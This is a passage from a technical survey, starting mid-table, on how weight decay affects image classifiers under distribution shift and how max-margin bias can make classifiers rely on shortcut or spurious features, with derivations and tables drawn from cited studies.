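|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.8 | 80.3 | | 85.5 | |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.3 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 75.6 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 31.7 | 46.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | +6.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.1 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 68.8 | +21.3 |

The transformer does much better on paintings than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest, but no better than expected on new photographs. These expectations come from a line through only two points, which is a weak baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 models, and when a shifted test set has fewer classes, they compute accuracy on the unshifted set over the same classes.

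A model can gain more accuracy under shift than on ImageNet without gaining effective robustness. From the smaller ResNet to the larger, accuracy rises by 10.5 points on ImageNet, 12.2 on ImageNetV2 and 14.9 on ImageNet-C, although both models lie exactly on the line. Similarly, a stronger L2 penalty that raised ImageNet accuracy by 1 point and ImageNet-C accuracy by 1.4 would add no effective robustness.

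A method can also raise effective robustness ρ by lowering ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore report relative robustness τ as well, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings. On a test of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but average relative robustness for ResNet50 models was −8.5 points, so a ResNet50 without adversarial training was still the better choice.

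### What held in 2020 and what changed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. On natural shifts, meaning unmodified photographs from another source, almost every robustness method of the time left models with about the accuracy predicted from their standard ImageNet accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference from that prediction. Across models with some special treatment, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated weakly with effective robustness on artificial image corruptions (0.24) and not appreciably with that on adversarial attacks (−0.05). Training on much more data was the main exception, but its benefit was modest and unreliable. The best such model cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while a ResNet101 that had seen 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Methods improved accuracy more on renditions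 than on new photographs, with effective robustness on ImageNet-R of up to 29.1 points from extra data and 11.2 from a combination of heavy image distortions.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar trends outside ImageNet, in satellite images, wildlife photographs and fogged versions of CIFAR-10. The trend did not hold for CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise or for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test images come from a hospital not seen in training. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on the new one, and much of that spread remained after averaging over ten training runs. On such a dataset, comparing one run at each of two penalty strengths would show almost nothing about the penalty's effect.

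Models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, start out with high effective robustness but lose part of it when they are fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower dataset. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) recovers much of the loss by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on six shifted test sets by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points.

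Hwang and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can undo the robustness gained from more pretraining data. They fine-tuned each model on one of eight small ImageNet variants at a time and tested it on the rest. The transformer in the table above, pretrained on LAION-2B, lost 28.5 points on ImageNet itself, averaged over the eight variants. The same architecture pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet lost 1.0. More data is still the strongest single source of robustness to new nuisance values, but the settings of later training, including weight decay, matter more than they seemed to in 2020.

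### Experiments that vary the penalty

The study of concurrent shifts by Jeon and colleagues does not sweep weight decay, so it doesn't show the penalty's effect. Its general hyperparameter grid varies only the learning rate, with three values from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the controlled datasets and five from 0.001 to 0.00001 on the real-world ones. The batch size (128) and the optimiser (Adam) stay fixed.

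In the study, a ResNet18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4% accuracy across the controlled datasets and shifts. The best method of randomly distorting the training images raised this to 71.5%, and starting from ImageNet weights without those distortions raised it to 81.5%. The training sets were small, mostly between about 50 and 1,600 images, which favours pretraining. Still, an L2 penalty that added a percentage point or two would have a small effect compared with either method.

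Miller and colleagues come closest to a direct test of regularisation in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, and compared accuracy on the original test set with accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected one. The models' accuracies on the two sets followed a single linear trend (R² = 0.99), and further experiments with fog and with satellite images gave the same result. This suggests that tuning regularisation changes accuracy on both kinds of image together, without adding effective robustness. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the L2 penalty, and because the models' accuracies vary widely, an R² of 0.99 is compatible with an offset of about one percentage point from the trend.

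iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras at new locations. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on it with and without weight decay. The networks with some weight decay lay above the trend of those with none, so they had positive effective robustness. But the most accurate networks, on both the old and the new cameras, used no weight decay. Relative robustness is meant to detect this pattern, which a paper that reported only ρ could have presented as a success for the penalty.

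For models with large-scale pretraining, hyperparameters other than weight decay affect robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under distribution shift that differed by up to 8 points. Changing hyperparameters can therefore move these models off the linear trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, and weight decay could in principle have a large effect too.

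The available tests don't suggest that weight decay has much effect on robustness. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) varied learning rate, weight decay, number of passes and batch size while fine-tuning a CLIP model. Learning rate and the number of passes influenced effective robustness when the shift broke a link between tint and label. Batch size mattered most when the shift introduced images outside the range of the training data. Weight decay appears in neither finding. Hwang and colleagues varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1 during fine-tuning, and the models with the largest pretraining sets remained far less robust than models with less pretraining data.

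Direct sweeps of λ are therefore few, and they either use fine-tuning or vary other settings along with the penalty. The literature lacks a series of networks trained from scratch on ImageNet at increasing λ, starting from zero, with accuracies reported on ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. Without one, nobody can say at which λ the benefit on these test sets levels off, or whether there is much benefit at all. The CIFAR-10.2 result suggests that the best λ for ordinary accuracy would also be about the best for new photographs, but this inference may not hold for noise, where the trend breaks down.

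### Adversarial training, where sweeps exist

Researchers who train networks on adversarial images have studied the penalty more carefully, because these networks overfit badly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied weight decay from 0 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The best value was 0.0005, which most earlier papers had used, and omitting weight decay lowered accuracy under attack by 5.06 points. Ghiasi and colleagues found an optimum of 0.00089 for attacks of the same strength, and much larger values led to underfitting.

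*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used a weight decay of 0.05 and found that neither smaller nor larger values improved the robustness of a vision transformer or of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. This value is a hundred times the best one in the 2020 sweep, but the two are not comparable because the networks and training recipes differ.

The best weight decay can depend strongly on the rest of the training setup. Ghiasi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. With a weight decay of 0.0005, which had worked best with plain SGD, accuracy was 58.1% on ordinary images and 22.6% under attack. After a new search they chose 0.00281, which raised the figures to 62.2% and 26.4%. Both gains are about 4 points, so the new value seems to have improved the classifier generally rather than its resistance to attacks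 in particular.

Their adaptive method keeps the penalty's gradient at a fixed multiple c of the cross-entropy gradient, so the coefficient at step t is

γₜ = c ‖∇C‖ / ‖w‖

Ghiasi and colleagues compared this with the best fixed coefficient on six datasets, with these changes in accuracy, in points:

| Dataset | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.2 | +4.6 |
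| Tiny ImageNet | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| SVHN | +1.0 | +2.9 |
| FashionMNIST | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Flowers | −0.6 | +6.9 |

In five of the six cases, accuracy under attack improved by more than accuracy on ordinary images. The Flowers result is the clearest sign of a benefit specific to robustness, since ordinary accuracy fell slightly. For the others, one would need a trend line for adversarially trained models to know how much of the gain to expect from the change in ordinary accuracy alone. On the full ImageNet, the adaptive method did only about as well as a fixed coefficient.

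Adversarial results are little help in predicting accuracy on images with added snow or on paintings. An attack searches for the most damaging small change to each image, whereas fog changes every image in a similar way and often by a lot. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between resistance to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the λ that performs best in an adversarial sweep is no guide to the best λ for new photographs.

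### Classes that lose accuracy

Average accuracy over 1,000 classes can also hide a penalty's effect on individual classes. For *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet at a range of weight decay values, with 20 runs for each, and measured accuracy on each class. As weight decay increased, accuracy improved on some classes and got worse on others.

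For each class, they then ran a statistical test of the hypothesis that the regulariser raises accuracy, and counted the classes for which they could reject it at a given confidence level. For comparison, the table includes random cropping, which trains the network on randomly chosen parts of each picture.

| Network and regulariser | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, weight decay | 39.4% | 30.3% | 15.3% |
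| DenseNet121, weight decay | 33.8% | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, weight decay | 85.5% | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| ResNet50, random cropping | 5.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

If weight decay made no difference to any class, a test at 95% confidence would still reject the hypothesis of no difference for about 5% of classes. The share for ResNet50 is far higher, at 30.3%. The share for ConvNeXt is so large that weight decay probably lowered its average accuracy too, which would be a plainer failure than lowering accuracy on some classes while raising it on the rest.

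Balestriero and colleagues had expected weight decay to be fairer across classes than cropping, because the penalty uses no information about the images. Cropping can remove the part of an image that identifies the object, and it does so more often for some classes than for others. They explain theoretically why image distortions are unfair, but they offer no equally specific explanation for weight decay.

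These results all come from ordinary test photographs, but they also matter for shifted images, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a change in λ happened to favour those 200 classes, accuracy on ImageNet-R would rise even if the network had become no better at recognising paintings. Taori and colleagues remove most of this problem by computing ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes.

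### Robustness early in training

The penalty acts throughout training, and a recent result suggests that the timing matters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared the internal features that a ResNet18 computes from a clean image with those it computes from a corrupted copy. In the first layers, which respond to edges and textures, these features were most alike early in training and then became less similar, especially when the corruption was more severe. Deeper layers showed no such trend.

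To test whether the early state of these layers was useful, Yang and colleagues froze the first layers as they stood at different points in training and retrained all the layers above them. The loss surface on perturbed images was flatter when the frozen layers came from the early phase and steeper when they came from later phases. A flatter surface often goes with robustness. On these measurements, the fading occurs in the first layers, but the whole network's accuracy on corrupted images may well keep rising because the deeper layers keep improving.

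Two training methods use this finding. The first stops updating the first layers early in training. The second lets training run on, then resets those layers to an early snapshot and continues with a much lower learning rate for them. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with the first method and 43.1% with the second. The first method also improved the mCE of MobileNetV2, a smaller network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, from 95.8 to 92.8, while its accuracy on clean images slipped from 84.6% to 84.2%. An increase in effective robustness should look like this, with a gain on corrupted images and only a small loss on clean ones, and no weight decay experiment on these test sets has shown it as clearly.

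Weight decay may even work against this effect. It keeps the weights of normalised layers rotating at a steady rate, which gives the first layers more opportunity to lose what they learned early on. Reducing the decay on those layers alone would be a simple test. The idea is a guess for now, because the two methods of Yang and colleagues act on the updates and not on the penalty.

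## Why a small-norm classifier can prefer a shortcut

A classifier that fails to recognise a duck in a forest probably learned to rely on a shortcut, the water in its training images. Among classifiers that fit those images equally well, the L2 penalty favours the one with the smallest weights, so it affects which features the classifier relies on. Whether this helps depends on whether the shortcut or the intended feature needs smaller weights, and in some simple datasets the shortcut does.

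### The maximum-margin limit

Take a linear classifier with score w·x and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. If the data are separable, some w gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The smallest such vector is

ŵ = the w that minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

The boundary that ŵ defines lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, at a distance of 1/‖ŵ‖, so the direction of ŵ is called the max-margin direction.

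Cross-entropy leads to this direction with or without a penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under plain gradient descent with no penalty the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ grows much more slowly than log t. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that the weights that minimise cross-entropy plus λ‖w‖² approach the same direction as λ goes to zero, and extended the result to more than two classes. An unpenalised run is therefore heading for the solution that a vanishing L2 penalty would select.

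The cross-entropy loss on an example is about e^(−m) when its margin m is large, so the weight norm affects which examples matter most. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two candidate directions, each of length 1. Direction P gives every example a margin of 0.5. Direction Q gives 999 examples a margin of 2 and the last one a margin of 0.4. At norm 1, Q has a much lower loss. At a large norm t, the total losses are about 1,000e^(−0.5t) for P and e^(−0.4t) for Q, since Q's other 999 terms become negligible. P becomes better once t exceeds log(1,000)/0.1, or about 69. As the norm grows, the loss depends less on typical examples and more on the one with the smallest margin. A penalty strong enough to keep the norm below 69 would therefore select Q. Soudry and colleagues note that the solution for a fixed λ > 0 is generally not the max-margin one.

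Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to it shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Meanwhile, the loss falls as 1/t and soon looks negligible.

### When the shortcut gains nothing

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from a dataset in which the max-margin classifier behaves perfectly. Each example has two numbers, a core feature equal to y and a shortcut equal to By or −By, where B sets the shortcut's scale. The shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples. The margin has to be at least 1 on both kinds of example:

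w_core + B·w_short ≥ 1 (the shortcut agrees with the label)

w_core − B·w_short ≥ 1 (the shortcut disagrees)

Adding the two lines gives w_core ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w_core = 1 and w_short = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the shortcut zero weight if the training set contains even one exception, meaning an example on which the shortcut disagrees with the label, no matter how large B is.

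Gradient descent still puts weight on the shortcut for a long time. With B = 1 and an exponential loss, w_short settles where the gradients from the ordinary examples and the exceptions cancel, at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for p = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, roughly as log(0.6t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The ratio of shortcut weight to core weight is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To isolate it in neural networks, they took a dataset with equal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions and duplicated the ordinary ones until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicating examples doesn't change the max-margin solution, but the networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut.

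An L2 penalty has an effect similar to that of early stopping. Minimising cross-entropy plus λ‖w‖² on this dataset, again with p = 0.9 and B = 1, gives a ratio of 0.15 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.77 at λ = 1. The stronger penalty makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut relative to the core feature, though the core weight is still larger and the classifier still labels every exception correctly.

### Using noise to memorise the exceptions

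Real images also contain details that have nothing to do with the label, and a classifier can use them to memorise individual examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add such details to the problem. Their input has d numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The second number is the core feature, which always equals the label. The shortcut z equals the label 90% of the time in the training set and 10% of the time in the test set. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are independent random noise. The weights are w_z for the shortcut, w_y for the core feature and a vector w_e for the noise, and k is the number of exceptions in the training set.

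Using the core feature alone means w_y = 1, for a squared norm of 1. The alternative is to use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions:

1. Set w_z = 1/B. The shortcut then contributes +1 to the margin of each ordinary example and −1 to that of each exception, at a cost of 1/B² in squared norm.
2. Each exception now needs another 2 from the noise. In many dimensions, a noise vector's product with itself is about d, while its product with another noise vector is only around √d. Adding (2/d)·yᵢδᵢ to w_e for each exception i therefore raises that exception's margin by about 2 and barely affects the other examples.
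3. The k added vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to k × (2/d)² × d = 4k/d.

The total squared norm is about 4k/d + 1/B². With d = 100,000, k = 10 and B = 100, this is 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature. The noise weights change the margin of an ordinary example by only about 0.02. The shortcut classifier fits the training data with a far smaller norm, but it misclassifies new exceptions, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer and the memorised noise does not help.

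### What the theorem guarantees

These figures are an illustration. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes a harder comparison, because a classifier that leans on the core feature can also save on norm by using some noise and some of the shortcut. The theorem says that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- the number of training examples n is greater than N₀,
- k is at least 1 and less than n/10,
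- d ≥ C₁k log(3n), and
- B > C₂√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has B·w_z > w_y, so the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does. On new exceptions its margin is w_y − B·w_z plus random noise centred on zero, so its accuracy there is at most 50%.

The proof divides all separating classifiers into those with B·w_z > w_y and those with w_y ≥ B·w_z, and shows that the classifier with the smallest norm is in the first set. The shortcut-plus-noise classifier gives an upper bound on the smallest norm in the first set. A duality argument gives a lower bound for the second set, which is 1/(4 + d/n) if we use all n examples and ignore small random terms.

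For the illustration with n = 1,000, several ways of fitting the training data have these approximate costs:

| Classifier | Squared norm |
|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1 |
| Core feature and shortcut in equal parts, noise for the exceptions | 0.25 |
| Noise alone, memorising all 1,000 examples | 0.01 |
| Shortcut, noise for the exceptions | 0.0005 |

The first three all satisfy w_y ≥ B·w_z, and the lower limit for that set is 1/104, or 0.0096. The shortcut's advantage is therefore a factor of about 20, not 2,000. This factor is larger when there are too many examples to memorise. With a million examples, the lower limit rises to 0.24.

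The proof gives C₂ ≈ 0.69 but C₁ of more than five million, so for k = 10 and n = 1,000 the theorem's guarantee begins only at several hundred million noise dimensions. The example with d = 100,000 is far below that threshold, although the norm calculation still applies. The theorem is best read as a proof that the effect exists, without indicating how common it is.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

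Puli and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on such data. With d = 300, B = 10, n = 1,000 and no penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 training passes. The classifier correctly classified about 90% of new ordinary examples and about 30% of new exceptions, which make up nine-tenths of the test set.

They attribute this failure to the max-margin bias, but the numbers don't quite fit that explanation. About 100 of the 1,000 training examples are exceptions, so using the shortcut plus noise would require a squared weight norm of 4 × 100/300 + 1/100 = 1.34, more than using the core feature alone. This sum leaves out the random effects of the noise on ordinary examples, which increase the required norm further. The max-margin classifier should therefore rely more on the core feature here. Training had probably not come close to the max-margin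 solution, even though the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, and the slow convergence that Nagarajan and colleagues describe seems a better explanation.

The experiment with an L2 penalty used d = 800, with B = 10 and n = 1,000. At this size the same sum gives 0.51, so the max-margin solution itself probably favours the shortcut. With a coefficient of λ = 10⁻⁸, test accuracy was about 50%, better than without the penalty but no better than guessing. Smaller coefficients changed little, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty at all. (The figure of below 40% comes from the run with d = 300, so it doesn't measure what the penalty added.)

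The gain at 10⁻⁸ is hard to interpret. The penalty was AdamW's weight decay, and at a typical learning rate of 0.001 this coefficient would shrink a weight by about one part in a million over 100,000 steps. It is odd that so little decay changed the accuracy, so the result needs repeating. The choice of optimiser may also matter. Soudry and colleagues warn that the bias towards the max-margin direction changes under Adam, while Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar bias under Adam.

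Larger coefficients do harm, as expected. Under a very strong penalty, w points along the average of y·x, which here is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut, 1 for the core feature and nearly 0 for each noise input. Multiplying each weight by the size of its input gives contributions to the score in the ratio 80 to 1, so the classifier follows the shortcut on every image and gets 10% of the test set right. Puli and colleagues give a similar explanation, that for a fixed weight norm, a feature with B = 10 lowers the loss more. The classifier can also prefer the shortcut when λ is tiny, because memorising a few exceptions then adds little to the penalty, whereas when λ is large the exceptions have little effect on w. Between these extremes, the result depends on the data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses it mathematically for squared error instead of cross-entropy.

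### Equal margins

If large differences between margins are part of the problem, a training method could aim for equal margins instead. Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues considers a classifier whose margin is the same number b > 0 on every training example. If d < n and the training set contains both ordinary examples and exceptions, then with probability 1 the only such classifier is

w = [0, b, 0, …, 0]

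which uses the core feature and nothing else.

The margins can be equal only if the noise contributes one fixed amount to every ordinary example and another to every exception. With fewer noise dimensions than examples, random noise cannot do this unless its weights are all zero. The core feature and the shortcut must then produce b on their own, so w_y + B·w_z = b and w_y − B·w_z = b, which gives w_z = 0.

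Cross-entropy does not favour equal margins, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. An L2 penalty doesn't equalise them either, because it penalises large weights, and a large-scale feature produces a large score from a small weight. Adding a penalty on the squared score removes this advantage. On the synthetic data with d = 300, a classifier trained with such a penalty reached 100% test accuracy, and related losses also help on real photographs. When d is greater than n, the theorem no longer applies, because the classifier can then use the noise to equalise the margins in many ways.

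### How large the shortcut has to be

In the model of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut is cheap because B is large. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Assume that n is much larger than d and d much larger than k, so that the noise can memorise the exceptions but not the whole dataset. Let the shortcut supply a share q of the margin on ordinary examples and the core feature the rest. Ignoring the small effect of the noise on other examples, the squared norm is

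(1 − q)² + q²(1/B² + 4k/d)

and it is smallest at q = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). On a new exception the margin is about 1 − 2q, since the two features now oppose each other. For k = 10 and d = 100,000:

| B | Share from the shortcut | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 80% | −0.60 |
| 10 | 99% | −0.98 |

The classifier switches from the core feature to the shortcut at about B = 1, where the two have the same scale. The theorem requires B > 69 with these values of k and d, so its condition is much stricter than necessary. Dividing each input by its standard deviation would set B to 1 and remove the shortcut's advantage. The result therefore depends heavily on scale, and nobody sets B directly in a deep network because the network learns its own features.

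Scale has to be judged against what the core feature costs, though. In this model the core feature is a single number that separates the classes perfectly, with a squared norm of 1. Separating real objects by shape takes many weights. Nagarajan and colleagues computed random features of handwritten digits, fitted a max-margin classifier to them and found that its norm grew with the number of training examples, perhaps because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Fitting only the exceptions therefore takes a smaller norm than fitting everything. They call this gap a geometric skew and measure it by the ratio

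κ = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖

Here w_min is the smallest vector of core weights that fits the exceptions, and w_all the smallest that fits all the examples. For a shortcut of scale 1 that is independent of the core features within each class, they prove, in simplified form,

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_short ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ = 0.01, the shortcut weight is at least 0.8, and reversing the shortcut lowers a margin of about 1 by at least 1.6, which makes the prediction wrong. If κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and reversing the shortcut does little harm. The lower bound holds only if the shortcut's scale or the norm of the core weights is large enough, because a very faint shortcut isn't worth using. A core feature that needs large weights can therefore have the same effect as a large B.

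In the digit experiment, a max-margin classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an extra input that represented background colour. As the share of training images in which this input agreed with the label rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy on test images with the reversed background fell steadily. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line that correlated with the class lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy when that correlation was removed.

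Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight doesn't have to cause errors. In one of their runs, with d = 200 and n = 1,000, the classifier put some weight on the shortcut and still had 100% test accuracy. The objection is fair for small shortcut weights, but when κ is very small, the bound guarantees a weight large enough to outweigh a margin of 1.

In neural networks, the shortcut's simplicity also matters. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a two-layer network on strings of +1s and −1s, so all the inputs had the same scale. The core feature was the product of certain entries and the shortcut was the product of others, so each feature's difficulty depended on how many entries it used. Shortcuts with few entries slowed the learning of the core feature, and so did shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature. Strengthening the shortcut's correlation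 with the label made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. The network saw fresh examples throughout, so memorising exceptions could not explain the delay. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. When the dataset was limited, slower learning was accompanied by lower final accuracy.

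### More weights than examples

Memorising takes spare capacity, so a possible cause is overparameterisation, which means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit all its training examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear problem with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise inputs. Both features have the same average size, so the shortcut has no advantage in scale. But the core feature has a variance of 1 around its mean, which gives it the wrong sign on about 16% of examples, while the spurious feature tracks its attribute almost exactly.

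A classifier that uses the core feature then has to memorise a constant fraction of the n examples, so its squared norm grows in proportion to n. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, the examples on which the spurious attribute and the label disagree, so its squared norm grows with the number of those examples. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and there are enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group. Without noise inputs, training that gives every group equal total weight keeps worst-group error below a quarter in the corresponding large-sample case.

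Puli and colleagues argue that a classifier can prefer the shortcut without being overparameterised. A corollary of Theorem 1 covers cases with d < n, but with the proof's constants it applies only from about 100 million training examples upwards, and even then only to a handful of exceptions. Their run with d = 300 and 1,000 examples is more practical evidence that a classifier with fewer weights than examples can fail, though slow convergence may have caused that failure. They also trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples with d = 100 and B = 10, and its test accuracy stayed below 50%, but with 200 hidden units it had far more weights than examples.

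On real images, the effect of model size depends on the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues found that when training weighted groups equally, a very narrow ResNet10 had a worst-group error of 25.6% on CelebA, while wider networks that fitted every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, where they trained classifiers on top of a frozen network, the error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, so a smaller model did not prevent shortcut learning.

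The max-margin limit explains why equal weighting stops working in large models. The limit depends only on which examples lie closest to the boundary, so multiplying an example's loss by ten does not move it, although removing examples can. When the 2020 study discarded images until all groups were the same size, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

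A strong L2 penalty also makes group weighting matter again, because it keeps the classifier away from the max-margin limit. With equally weighted groups, a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error. Sagawa and colleagues then varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 for a classifier with 10,000 random features on Waterbirds, and under plain ERM, worst-group error stayed poor at every value. A stronger penalty makes the classifier reduce the average training loss instead of fitting the hardest examples. If nearly all the training birds match their backgrounds, relying on the background is still a good way to lower that average.

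## When the penalty shrinks a spurious feature and when it enlarges it

As the strength λ of an L2 penalty goes to zero, the trained classifier approaches the max-margin classifier. In practice λ is a fixed positive number. Its effect on a spurious feature is easiest to calculate if we replace cross-entropy with squared error, the squared difference between the score and the label. Linear regression with squared error and an L2 penalty is called ridge regression.

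### Two correlated features

Take a core feature c and a spurious feature s, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be r = 0.8. The label y equals c, so the ideal model has a weight of 1 on c and 0 on s. With unlimited data, ridge regression minimises

E(y − w_c·c − w_s·s)² + λ(w_c² + w_s²)

and setting the derivatives to zero gives

w_c = (1 + λ − r²) / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

w_s = rλ / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

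For the accuracies in this table, the two features are Gaussian and the class is the sign of c. In the last column, s is independent of c at test time.

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | Accuracy, correlation intact | Accuracy, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 93.3% | 85.2% |
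| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 91.1% | 79.1% |

As λ increases, the spurious weight rises from zero, peaks at λ = √(1 − r²) = 0.6 and then falls, because a strong penalty pushes every weight towards zero. The ratio of spurious to core weight keeps rising towards a limit of 0.8. The classifier's decisions depend only on this ratio, so accuracy keeps falling after λ = 0.6 even though the spurious weight is shrinking.

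The penalty has this effect because it is smaller when similar features share the weight. A weight of 1 on c gives a penalty of λ, while weights of 0.5 on both c and s give a penalty of λ/2. Since s resembles c, sharing the weight equally adds a squared error of only 0.1, so it is better than using c alone once λ exceeds 0.2.

The sum and the difference of the two weights show the same thing more exactly:

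w_c + w_s = 1.8 / (1.8 + λ)

w_c − w_s = 0.2 / (0.2 + λ)

The sum and difference of the weights on c and s both start at 1 and shrink as λ grows. The difference shrinks much faster because c − s varies little in the data. The spurious weight is half the gap between the sum and the difference, so it grows whenever that gap widens.

### Many features and limited data

With unlimited data and no label noise, there is no reason to use a penalty at all. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli, covers the more realistic case in which the penalty also reduces overfitting. Each input has a core part x and a spurious part s, with d numbers in each. The label y is a linear function of x plus noise, and the inputs are Gaussian. For a trained model f, the amount of learned spurious correlation is

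C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y)

where x̃ is the core part of an unrelated example. With images, this amounts to pasting a truck over the boat in a photograph and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". If it does, only the background can be responsible. In the two-feature example C equals r·w_s, which is 0, 0.11, 0.20 and 0.05 at the four values of λ.

Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine the weights, the expected value of C is exactly zero. Least squares then recovers the true weights plus an error that comes from the label noise, and this noise has nothing to do with s. For λ > 0, Theorem 1 says that when the number of examples n grows in proportion to d, C is very likely to be close to

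θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

Here θ is the vector of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P sets the core coordinates to zero and keeps the spurious ones. The number τ is an effective penalty, the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right-hand side is positive, so τ is always larger than λ, and limited data therefore act like an additional penalty. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, τ can be up to 1.67 times λ. With unlimited data τ equals λ, and for two features the formula reduces to r·w_s.

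Bombari and Mondelli also derive upper bounds on C that explain which shortcuts a model learns. For a small penalty, the bound is proportional to τ. It is larger when the core part almost determines the spurious part, and when the spurious part varies strongly in a single direction. They measure simplicity by this variation, since a plain blue background changes in fewer ways than a cluttered harbour.

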